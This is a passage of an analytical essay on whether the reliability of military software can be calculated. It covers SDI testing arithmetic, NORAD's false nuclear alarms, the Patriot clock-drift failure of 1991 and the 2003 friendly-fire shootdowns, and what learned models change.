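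It based that opinion mainly on experience with other large programs. The long-distance telephone network became highly dependable only after years of heavy use and correction. The closest military precedent was Safeguard, an earlier missile-defence system, which engineers tested against one or two missiles at a time. While testing the prototype, they discovered that they had designed it to tolerate the wrong set of faults. The design was flexible enough for them to correct this within weeks, but they needed the tests to find the mistake.

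Backup systems could also cause trouble. The space shuttle carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program in case the four failed. On an early launch attempt, the fifth could not synchronise with the others, and NASA postponed the flight.

SDI officials replied that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. The comparison with Minuteman is weak because, as the Eastport group noted, missiles fly separately. Aegis is a better precedent, but its crews could exercise at sea and report faults over many years.

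### What "arbitrary complexity" rules out

Slayton took the phrase "arbitrary complexity" from Frederick Brooks, who was optimistic about the SDI software. Brooks told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why engineers could not build it with existing methods.

In his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1987), Brooks contrasted software with physics. Physicists also study complicated things, but they expect to find simple laws underneath. Programmers don't expect this, because much of the complexity they face comes from other people's decisions. Two agencies' radars might report position in different formats, perhaps because separate committees chose them in different years. No law explains the difference, so the programmer has to learn each case separately, and the next reorganisation may change it. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes the essay's related remark that software is unusually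 complex for its size because no two parts are alike.

A physicist can work out from first principles how much energy a laser needs to burn through a missile's skin, but no comparable principle gives the probability that two million lines of code will fail. An analyst could still estimate that probability by sampling, as a fire insurer does, so Slayton's conclusion depends on whether sampling fails too.

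Neural networks don't fit neatly into Parnas's distinction. They consist mostly of continuous functions, so in principle a small enough change in input causes only a small change in output. But the output can change so steeply that altering a few pixels makes a network classify a tank as a bus. Engineers therefore cannot test a network at two points and assume it will behave predictably between them, so sampling matters as much for neural networks as for ordinary software.

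### Three thousand trials or three billion hours

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen *n* clean trials wants to rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse. The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence, which means that a system as bad as that would pass every trial no more than one time in twenty. The smallest sufficient *n* satisfies

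(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the engineer needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 such trials. The seal in the first section passed twenty tests, which rules out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

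For a system that runs continuously, the chance of surviving *t* hours at a failure rate of λ per hour is e^(−λ*t*), and the same steps give *t* ≈ 3/λ. Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing to support that figure would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years.

These figures assume that no test fails. A single failure raises the amount of testing required from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. If engineers then fix the fault, they have, strictly speaking, made a new program. The Office of Technology Assessment held that earlier failure data no longer apply to a modified part.

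The formula does not include the size of the program or the number of its possible states. The office cites an estimate that testing every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one per second, would take 1.3 billion years. But testing 3,000 sums drawn at random from those that people enter would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the ways round the billion-hour problem. The most tempting is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can show without another impossibly long test. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had run a million tests on 27 separately written versions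 of a simple missile-interception program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst updates an initial belief on the evidence. If the analyst begins with no preference among failure rates, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the next *s* hours will also be free of failures is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 10,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 10,000. To be confident in a rate of one failure per billion hours after the test, an analyst must have been almost as confident before it began.

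### Starting with some confidence, or settling for less

One reply is that analysts have evidence about a program before testing it. A short program with a mathematical proof of correctness, or a new version of a program that has flown for years, deserves some initial trust. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian methods to use this evidence without assuming too much.

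In a simple version, the analyst states only a probability θ that the program has no faults at all. The method then places the remaining probability where it does the most harm to the claim, on a failure rate just above *p*, since a rate that low is the hardest to detect. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the true rate is below *p* is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

If θ, the prior probability that the program never fails, is 90 per cent, about 750 failure-free trials give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That is a quarter of the usual number. If θ is 10 per cent, the same confidence takes over 5,000 trials. The method helps much less when the target is one failure in a billion hours. An analyst who starts at 90 per cent confidence and runs the program for 10,000 hours without a failure ends up at 90.0001 per cent, so nearly all the confidence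 comes from the starting assumption. Learned models need a different starting assumption, because hardly anyone believes that an image classifier makes no errors.

A stronger reply is that many military systems do not need a failure rate close to one in a billion. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, set out the safety integrity levels that engineers use for functions that must work on demand. Even the most demanding level allows up to one failure in 10,000. The table adds the number of trials without a failure needed to show that a system's failure rate is below each level's upper limit.

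| Safety integrity level | Failures on demand | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

An armed force could run this many trials for a system that classifies images or recommends targets. If the system is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, checking about 860 outputs is enough to estimate its error rate to within two percentage points. Whether 10 per cent is acceptable depends on what the outputs lead to and how many there are. Even at one error in 1,000, a system that makes 10,000 recommendations in a campaign will make about ten bad ones.

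The same arithmetic supports Parnas's case even if ultra-high reliability wasn't required. SDI would have fought one battle, and Congress might have accepted a one-in-ten chance of catastrophic failure. Supporting even that claim would have taken about 30 tests that realistically reproduced a nuclear war.

### Tests that do not resemble the war

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the trials resemble how the system will be used. A force can work towards the first two conditions. Testers can film a thousand different trucks instead of counting a thousand video frames of one truck as separate trials, and commanders can freeze the software for a campaign. For a learned model in war, the resemblance between tests and use is likely to fail first, because it can fail on the first day even if the software is unchanged, and testers can't detect the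 failure from the test record.

Suppose a targeting model passes 3,000 trials, which supports an error rate below 0.1 per cent. In wartime, 5 per cent of its inputs are unlike anything in the trials, such as vehicles under a new kind of netting, and it gets 40 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate is then at least 2 per cent, twenty times the limit the tests supported. Another 30,000 trials of the old kind would make the test result look better without lowering the wartime rate. Changed conditions of use can also make ordinary software fail, as happened with the Patriot in 1991, but a learned model depends on its examples for everything it does.

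*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen even with varied training data. Developers might train a weapon's model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in those tests, they fit it more closely to Europe, and its performance in the tropics may get worse without anyone noticing. A model trained on forests may also misidentify vehicles in a desert.

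The position paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues draws on the wider record of brittle AI systems. It gives good reason to expect a weapon's error rate to rise outside its tests, but it does not measure that rise for any particular weapon, so it provides no factor for correcting a test result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that governments may seek out conflicts to test such weapons, since combat provides the conditions that a test range lacks.

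General AI benchmarks are an even poorer guide. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast them with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and there is no test for vehicles in general. A language model's score on puzzles measures puzzle-solving, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the model would fail at selecting targets. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to assume a model is as safe as a person with the same error rate, but a commander choosing between a model and an overworked staff would still want to know which makes more mistakes.

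Some of Parnas's premises apply less to today's decision-support software than to SDI. A campaign can last for weeks, so people can check outputs and correct the program during the fighting. A force could also test a new model in the war where it would be used, by running it alongside existing staff and acting on none of its outputs until the force had checked a random sample.

If analysts can verify 100 outputs a day, checking a sample of 860 takes about nine days. If the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys every month, the estimate would then be current for about three weeks. With changes every few days, the sample would mix several sets of conditions, and the resulting rate might not apply to the next set.

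## False warnings of nuclear attack

Early warning is a better candidate for calculation than missile defence. Nobody could rehearse a missile-defence battle, but the satellites, radars and computers that watched for Soviet missiles ran day and night for decades and produced enough false alarms to count. The fear was that a leader would believe a false alarm and order retaliation for an attack that had not happened, which specialists call inadvertent nuclear war. In the United States, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way.

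### Four alarms

In October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. The radar calculated distance from the time an echo took to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, much longer than one from a missile. The designers had not allowed for this, so the computers treated the moon as something far closer. NORAD's officers had reason to doubt the report because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. They quickly realized it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

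The alarm of 9 November 1979 began with software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was testing new computers on the same system that gave live warnings, and the simulation appeared on the live displays as an attack by 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive collection. A memorandum to President Carter, *False Alarm*, explained that the system automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The false data could therefore spread before anyone had assessed them. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not on board.

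PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers then checked the raw satellite data and the early-warning radars and found no sign of an attack. This took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, or eight according to the Archive's later collection.

UPI (2019) repeats the common story that an officer loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD could not reproduce the failure and its commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. But NORAD had foreseen the hazard, and its staff had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

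A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the false warning of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The command telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no indication of any launches and no display of what their own computers were sending. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

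*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the alarms, found that officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a more senior conference to end the incident and let everyone know there was no threat. But calling that conference also set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

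The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Engineers traced a six-second alarm on 28 May to the same component. After 3 June they added a software check to detect the error, but it did not work immediately when the error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Bomber crews started their engines again.

In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensors themselves were wrong. A new satellite system registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The warning reached Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, who had to report to his superiors. Soviet radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack because any missiles would still have been out of range. Within about five minutes, Petrov reported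 a false alarm. He later said that he distrusted the new system and did not believe the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed.

In 1979 and 1980, American officers had data from sensors that the fault had not affected. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect the missile itself, so few natural events can trigger both at once. Petrov had to decide before he had a second source, so he relied on his idea of what an attack would look like. That is a weaker check because an enemy who knew about it could begin with a small strike.

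### The counts and the repairs

Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of response to a possible attack. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brings in the president.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
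|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, followed computer faults. The other two concerned a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch of four missiles, one of which seemed at first as if it might be heading for the United States. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980.

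The count was incomplete because, before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data produced by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen told the senators that such data might appear two or three times a year.

Engineers repaired the faults they had found. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and software to check that each one matched the data behind it. Line checks no longer looked like attack warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD also got its separate test facility, which cost $16 million. GAO judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable.

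After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, warned Carter in 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alarm. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, found that false events had continued.

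### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of nuclear near misses to test Perrow's normal accidents theory against the high reliability school. Nuclear weapons should have been a favourable case for the high reliability school, because governments badly wanted to avoid an accident and had the money, discipline and backup systems to prevent one. The high reliability school predicted that backups would catch errors and that the organisations would learn from them, while Perrow's theory predicted that the safeguards would cause some of the trouble.

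Much of the record fits Perrow's argument. The 1979 alarm came from a test, the one on 3 June 1980 from a message meant to check the lines, and the one on 6 June from an attempt to find the fault. NORAD had also been slow to learn. In 1979 it was still letting test data reach a live warning system, seventeen years after a test tape had contributed to a false alarm. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a real missile was heading for Florida.

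According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape when the faults lay in the design of the command system. He also thought the alarms could have turned out much worse during a political crisis or Soviet missile tests.

Another hazard came from the interaction between the two countries' systems, so neither side could have found it by examining only its own equipment. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, mistake this for preparation to attack, and raise their own alert. An official replied that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

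Defenders of the system pointed out that people had caught every false alarm. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the whole system had "worked properly" because officers corrected the machines' errors. According to Time, Brown told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. But GAO auditors testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

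Some evidence supports the defenders. No alarm in the senators' count led to a missile attack conference, the independent sensors worked, and fighters took off in November 1979 but not in June 1980. But the officers' task was easier than it would have been in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that low tension in 1979 made people sceptical of the warning from the beginning.

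In a crisis, NORAD's procedures could have weakened the check against false alarms. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that warnings from any two could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. Severe political tension could count as the intelligence warning, so one faulty sensor could then be enough. This is a common-cause problem, because the crisis that makes leaders more ready to launch also removes one of the safeguards against a false alarm.

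Officers had recognised stray data as false, but Hart and Goldwater also questioned whether they would have recognised a real attack that began while they were still looking for a computer fault. The defenders' argument does not resolve this doubt, because the number of false alarms caught does not measure how well officers would recognise a real attack in those conditions.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding argues that military accidents happen because contractors usually write the software in fixed stages, and operators get to try it only when major changes have become too expensive. NORAD's computers partly fit this explanation. Eight contractors and four contract offices had worked on them, and NORAD had to use standard military computers that were inadequate for its needs.

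GAO found no evidence that the purchasing process caused the false alarms, so Ding's theory does not fully explain them. The auditors blamed faulty procedures and weak software checks. Still, sending line checks in the format of an attack warning was a design mistake that someone could have found before any chip failed.

### From alarm rates to the chance of war

The most detailed attempt to put a number on this risk is by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used a fault tree and treated false alarms as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. For each kind of alarm, the calculation is roughly

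launches per year = alarms per year × chance that the alarm reaches leaders × chance that leaders launch.

The model adds up the results for the United States and Russia, in calm periods and in crises. It also includes nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. In a crisis, it allows an alarm from a single sensor to count as serious if officers cannot resolve it in time.

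The alarm rates came from records. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year on possible threats. It held either none or two threat assessment conferences a year, six in total. If those six were independent, the true rate was probably between 0.3 and 1.9 a year, which is a usable estimate.

Crises were harder to estimate. Barrett and colleagues took one crisis in 50 years, essentially the Cuban missile crisis, as the most likely rate, with a range from none to three, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They also estimated the chance that officers would fail to resolve an alarm before leaders had to decide. If officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the model puts that chance at e^(−*w*/*y*). With the model's most likely values for the United States in a crisis, officers need 3.5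 minutes on average. If the missiles seem to come from Russia, leaders have about 20 minutes, and the chance of an unresolved alarm is about 0.3 per cent. If they seem to come from a nearby submarine, leaders have just over three minutes, and the chance is about 40 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The median chance of war was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of results fell between 0.02 per cent and 7 per cent, or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 14. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the bottom of that range to 0.001 per cent.

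Their sensitivity analysis found four influential inputs: the time available for decisions, the number of serious alarms a year, the share of apparent attacks coming from submarines, and the chance that leaders would launch. The last has the least evidence behind it. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues (2013) bases the launch probability for calm periods on one case, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar as a possible American missile and Russia's leaders chose not to launch. The formula for updating the estimate from that case gives an average launch probability of one in three. The researchers had no case for crises, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two.

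These averages mostly reflect a lack of information. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that some inputs were probably too high and that the model left out many ways a war could start. For instance, it treats alarms as independent, so it omits a chain reaction between American and Russian alerts. They advised readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions, and it supports giving leaders more time to decide even though the absolute risk is uncertain. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the extra time would reduce the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

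The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war since 1975 is a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one rules out only annual probabilities above about 8 per cent. Such a period would be 99 per cent likely at the bottom of their range and 7 per cent likely at the top. The apparent agreement with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent a year adds little support, because Hellman was estimating nuclear war from all causes and Barrett and colleagues had borrowed his figures for the frequency of crises.

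The record of individual alarms proves even less. Five serious alarms, in 1960, 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995, passed without a launch. By the testing formula from the missile-defence debate, the highest launch rate compatible with this record at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent per alarm. Few people believe the rate is that high, but their reasons must rest on something other than the absence of a launch.

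An analyst could reduce the upper limit on the launch rate by counting more alarms. The senators' figures include 147 display conferences on possible threats in 18 months, and since none led to a launch, the limit falls to 2 per cent. But at nearly 100 such conferences a year, a 2 per cent launch rate would still mean about two wars a year. Almost none of these alarms reached anyone who could order a launch, so they are the wrong reference class for estimating what a president would do.

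NORAD could measure how often its system raised an alarm, and could have done so more accurately if it had logged computer faults earlier. But nobody could measure the chance that an alarm would lead to war, because leaders had hardly ever had to decide how to respond to one, and any future crisis would differ from the earlier ones. In a 2016 report for RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

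### What AI changes in warning systems

Computers have interpreted warning data since Thule, but they followed rules that people had written. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected governments to be slow to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations, because opponents can deceive a learned model with false inputs or corrupt its training data. They thought a country would accept more of this risk if it feared losing its ability to retaliate. They also thought faster automated processing of information could give leaders more time, which matters a great deal in the model by Barrett and colleagues.

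Horowitz and colleagues warned that poorly designed automation could make warning systems harder to understand and lead officers to trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. In the 1980 false alarms, officers rejected the warning because the numbers looked random, the command posts disagreed and the sensors showed nothing. A model that combined all the data into one assessment could hide those clues, and its mistakes might look more plausible than the scattered twos of 1980. Designers could reduce this danger by also giving officers the separate sensor readings.

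Developers could measure how often such a model raises false alarms by running it alongside the existing system, since the sensors pick up thousands of harmless events a year. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to use missile tests and simulations to estimate how often the model would miss one.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not specify how much of the warning that informs this decision may come from machines.

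A more accurate system might not lower the risk of war. In 1979 and early 1980, NORAD's officers evaluated a possible threat about once every four days, and all of these proved harmless, which gave the officers good reason to doubt the next one. If a new system cut serious false alarms from one a year to one in ten years, but leaders became ten times as likely to act on each one, the risk of inadvertent war would stay the same. An armed force could measure the fall in alarms within a decade or two, but it would have no comparable way to measure how much more readily leaders believed the remaining ones.

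## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Like NORAD's officers, air-defence crews decide whether something on a screen is an attack, but they do so far more often and may have only seconds. They also fire weapons, so their mistakes can kill people immediately. In 1991 a battery of the US Army's Patriot system did not fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

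A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. The Army first built the system for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Designers expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place, then move it so the enemy could not find it. In the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the Army instead used Patriots at fixed sites against Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound.

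### A clock that drifted

When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. The system then processes only the signals from a small window around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears in the window, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it. The system loses the target if the window is in the wrong place.

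The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and Patriot's computer could keep only 24 binary digits. It dropped the rest, so the calculated time ran slightly slow.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives the total error after various running times. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds behind. Each tenth had therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The rest is multiplication:

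clock error = number of tenths counted × 0.000000095 seconds

shift in the window = clock error × speed of the target

| Running time | Tenths of a second counted | Clock error | Shift in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the window had shifted by half its size, which took about 20 hours. By 100 hours, the window had shifted by two and a half times its size. The distances in the table imply a target moving at 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the window would still have been about 575 metres off after 100 hours.

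The same fault would have mattered much less in the war the designers had planned for. Against a target moving at twice the speed of sound, the clock error would have taken about 60 hours to shift the window by 137 metres, and the crew would have moved long before then.

On 11 February 1991, the Army's Patriot project office received data from recorders that the Israelis had attached to their Patriots, showing that the window had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of operation. American commanders had recorders too, but did not use them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. The project office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. On 25 February a Scud flew towards Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where one battery had been running for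 over 100 hours, probably since about the day of the warning. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit an Army barracks. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Preventing this failure did not require calculating a probability. The window shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent in 20 hours. Army officials did not do this sum because they thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more. They could have checked by asking the crews. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have controlled the problem until the new software arrived. Restarting would not have guaranteed an interception, since analysts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots stopped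 in 1991.

The error could be calculated exactly, but the designers wrongly estimated how people would use the system. This supports Slayton's point that designers build in assumptions about how a system will be used, which later go out of date. It doesn't show that the resulting risk was beyond calculation. Developers of a learned model are in a worse position, because they have no formula for how fast its errors grow as conditions move away from its training data.

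### Two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the Tornado's crew of two and the F/A-18's pilot. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its classified inquiry. John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, gives a fuller account of the two shootdowns in *Patriot Wars*. After the shootdowns, he led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

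Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, the missile-defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept Soviet warheads at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would be hostile, whereas Patriot covers lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 crews used it against Scuds because the engagements were too fast for a person to direct each step, and the Army continued to rely on it afterwards.

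The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The rules of engagement let batteries defend themselves against such missiles. An identification system should have exposed the mistake. A ground radar sends a coded query, and friendly aircraft automatically send back a coded reply. But missiles don't reply, so if an aircraft fails to reply, the check doesn't reveal that it has been misclassified as a missile.

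The identification mode in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly in the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot crews had little other information because communication links were poor and systems could not reliably match each other's radar tracks. Even a battery's link to its battalion headquarters, its closest connection, was sometimes weak.

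After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to look again before a battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's onboard seeker to find, and it found the F/A-18 instead.

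This is close to the kind of accident Perrow described. The standby order was a safeguard that told the crew to prepare, but because the automatic mode had been left on, following it caused the system to fire. The interference, the order and the seeker would each have been harmless alone. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

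### How rare errors add up

There were so many friendly flights over Iraq that even a very reliable system would have been dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the coalition deployed some 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had detected every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. In practice, a battery would have missed many flights and detected others repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions and concluded that even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly fire.

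Suppose that a battery misidentifies a friendly aircraft once in a million observations and makes 3 million observations during a war. The expected number of errors is three. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95 per cent.

This calculation reverses the testing formula from the missile-defence debate. An engineer would need about 3 million trials without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below one in a million, and the war would supply that many trials in a month. To keep the chance of even one error in that month below 5 per cent, the error rate would have to be no higher than about one in 58 million.

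The errors are probably not independent, because several batteries with the same software could misread the same aircraft, and one battery could misread it several times in a row. If the errors always came in groups of three, the expected number would still be three, but the chance of at least one would fall to 63 per cent, and the wars that had errors would have more of them on average.

The mix of friendly and hostile objects also determines how far a crew should trust an alarm. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and friendly sorties outnumbered them by more than 4,000 to one. If the system recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the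 same system would produce one false alarm for every 10,000 real ones. Trusting its alarms would therefore be reckless over Iraq, although it would be sensible in the heavy attack for which the Army had prepared its crews.

The friendly-fire rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, with a 95 per cent range from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Neither figure is a safe forecast for another war, partly because commanders changed the firing rules after each shootdown.

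But planners could have made a useful rough estimate before the invasion. They could expect tens of thousands of flights, and the identification system had already failed in exercises. If it failed on one flight in 100, for example, about 400 of every 40,000 flights would depend on the radar's classification, the crew's judgement and luck. This estimate would have been a strong argument for fixing the equipment or keeping aircraft away from the batteries, even though it would not have predicted two shootdowns.

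### Supervising an automatic weapon

For about 20 years, the Pentagon had required what it called "positive human control" over the automatic mode. Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term, and that in practice having someone at the control station was often enough to meet the requirement.

Hawley objects that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Operators who control a system directly have a fairly current picture of what it is doing, but those who only monitor it go through long periods in which nothing happens, then have to notice a problem, work out what the machine is doing and intervene, perhaps within seconds. An Army general described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." It gets worse when the machine performs well, because the crew gets less practice and has less reason to expect a mistake. Hawley therefore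 argues that automation can require more training, since operators have to understand how the machine reaches its decisions as well as how to operate it.

After 1991 the Army cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Training emphasised rote drills and getting crews certified. The Army taught its operators to trust the software, which led to automation bias. Operators add almost no protection when they have only the machine's classification to rely on and they believe it.

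Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper on automated air defence. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself is the source of this story, and people remember correct warnings better than mistaken ones. Still, he had based the paper on existing research into automation and on experience with Patriot, including reports of near misses in 1991. His warning is good evidence for Slayton's claim that history shows which kinds of failure to expect. The Army did not need an estimate of how often those failures would happen in order to lengthen its training.

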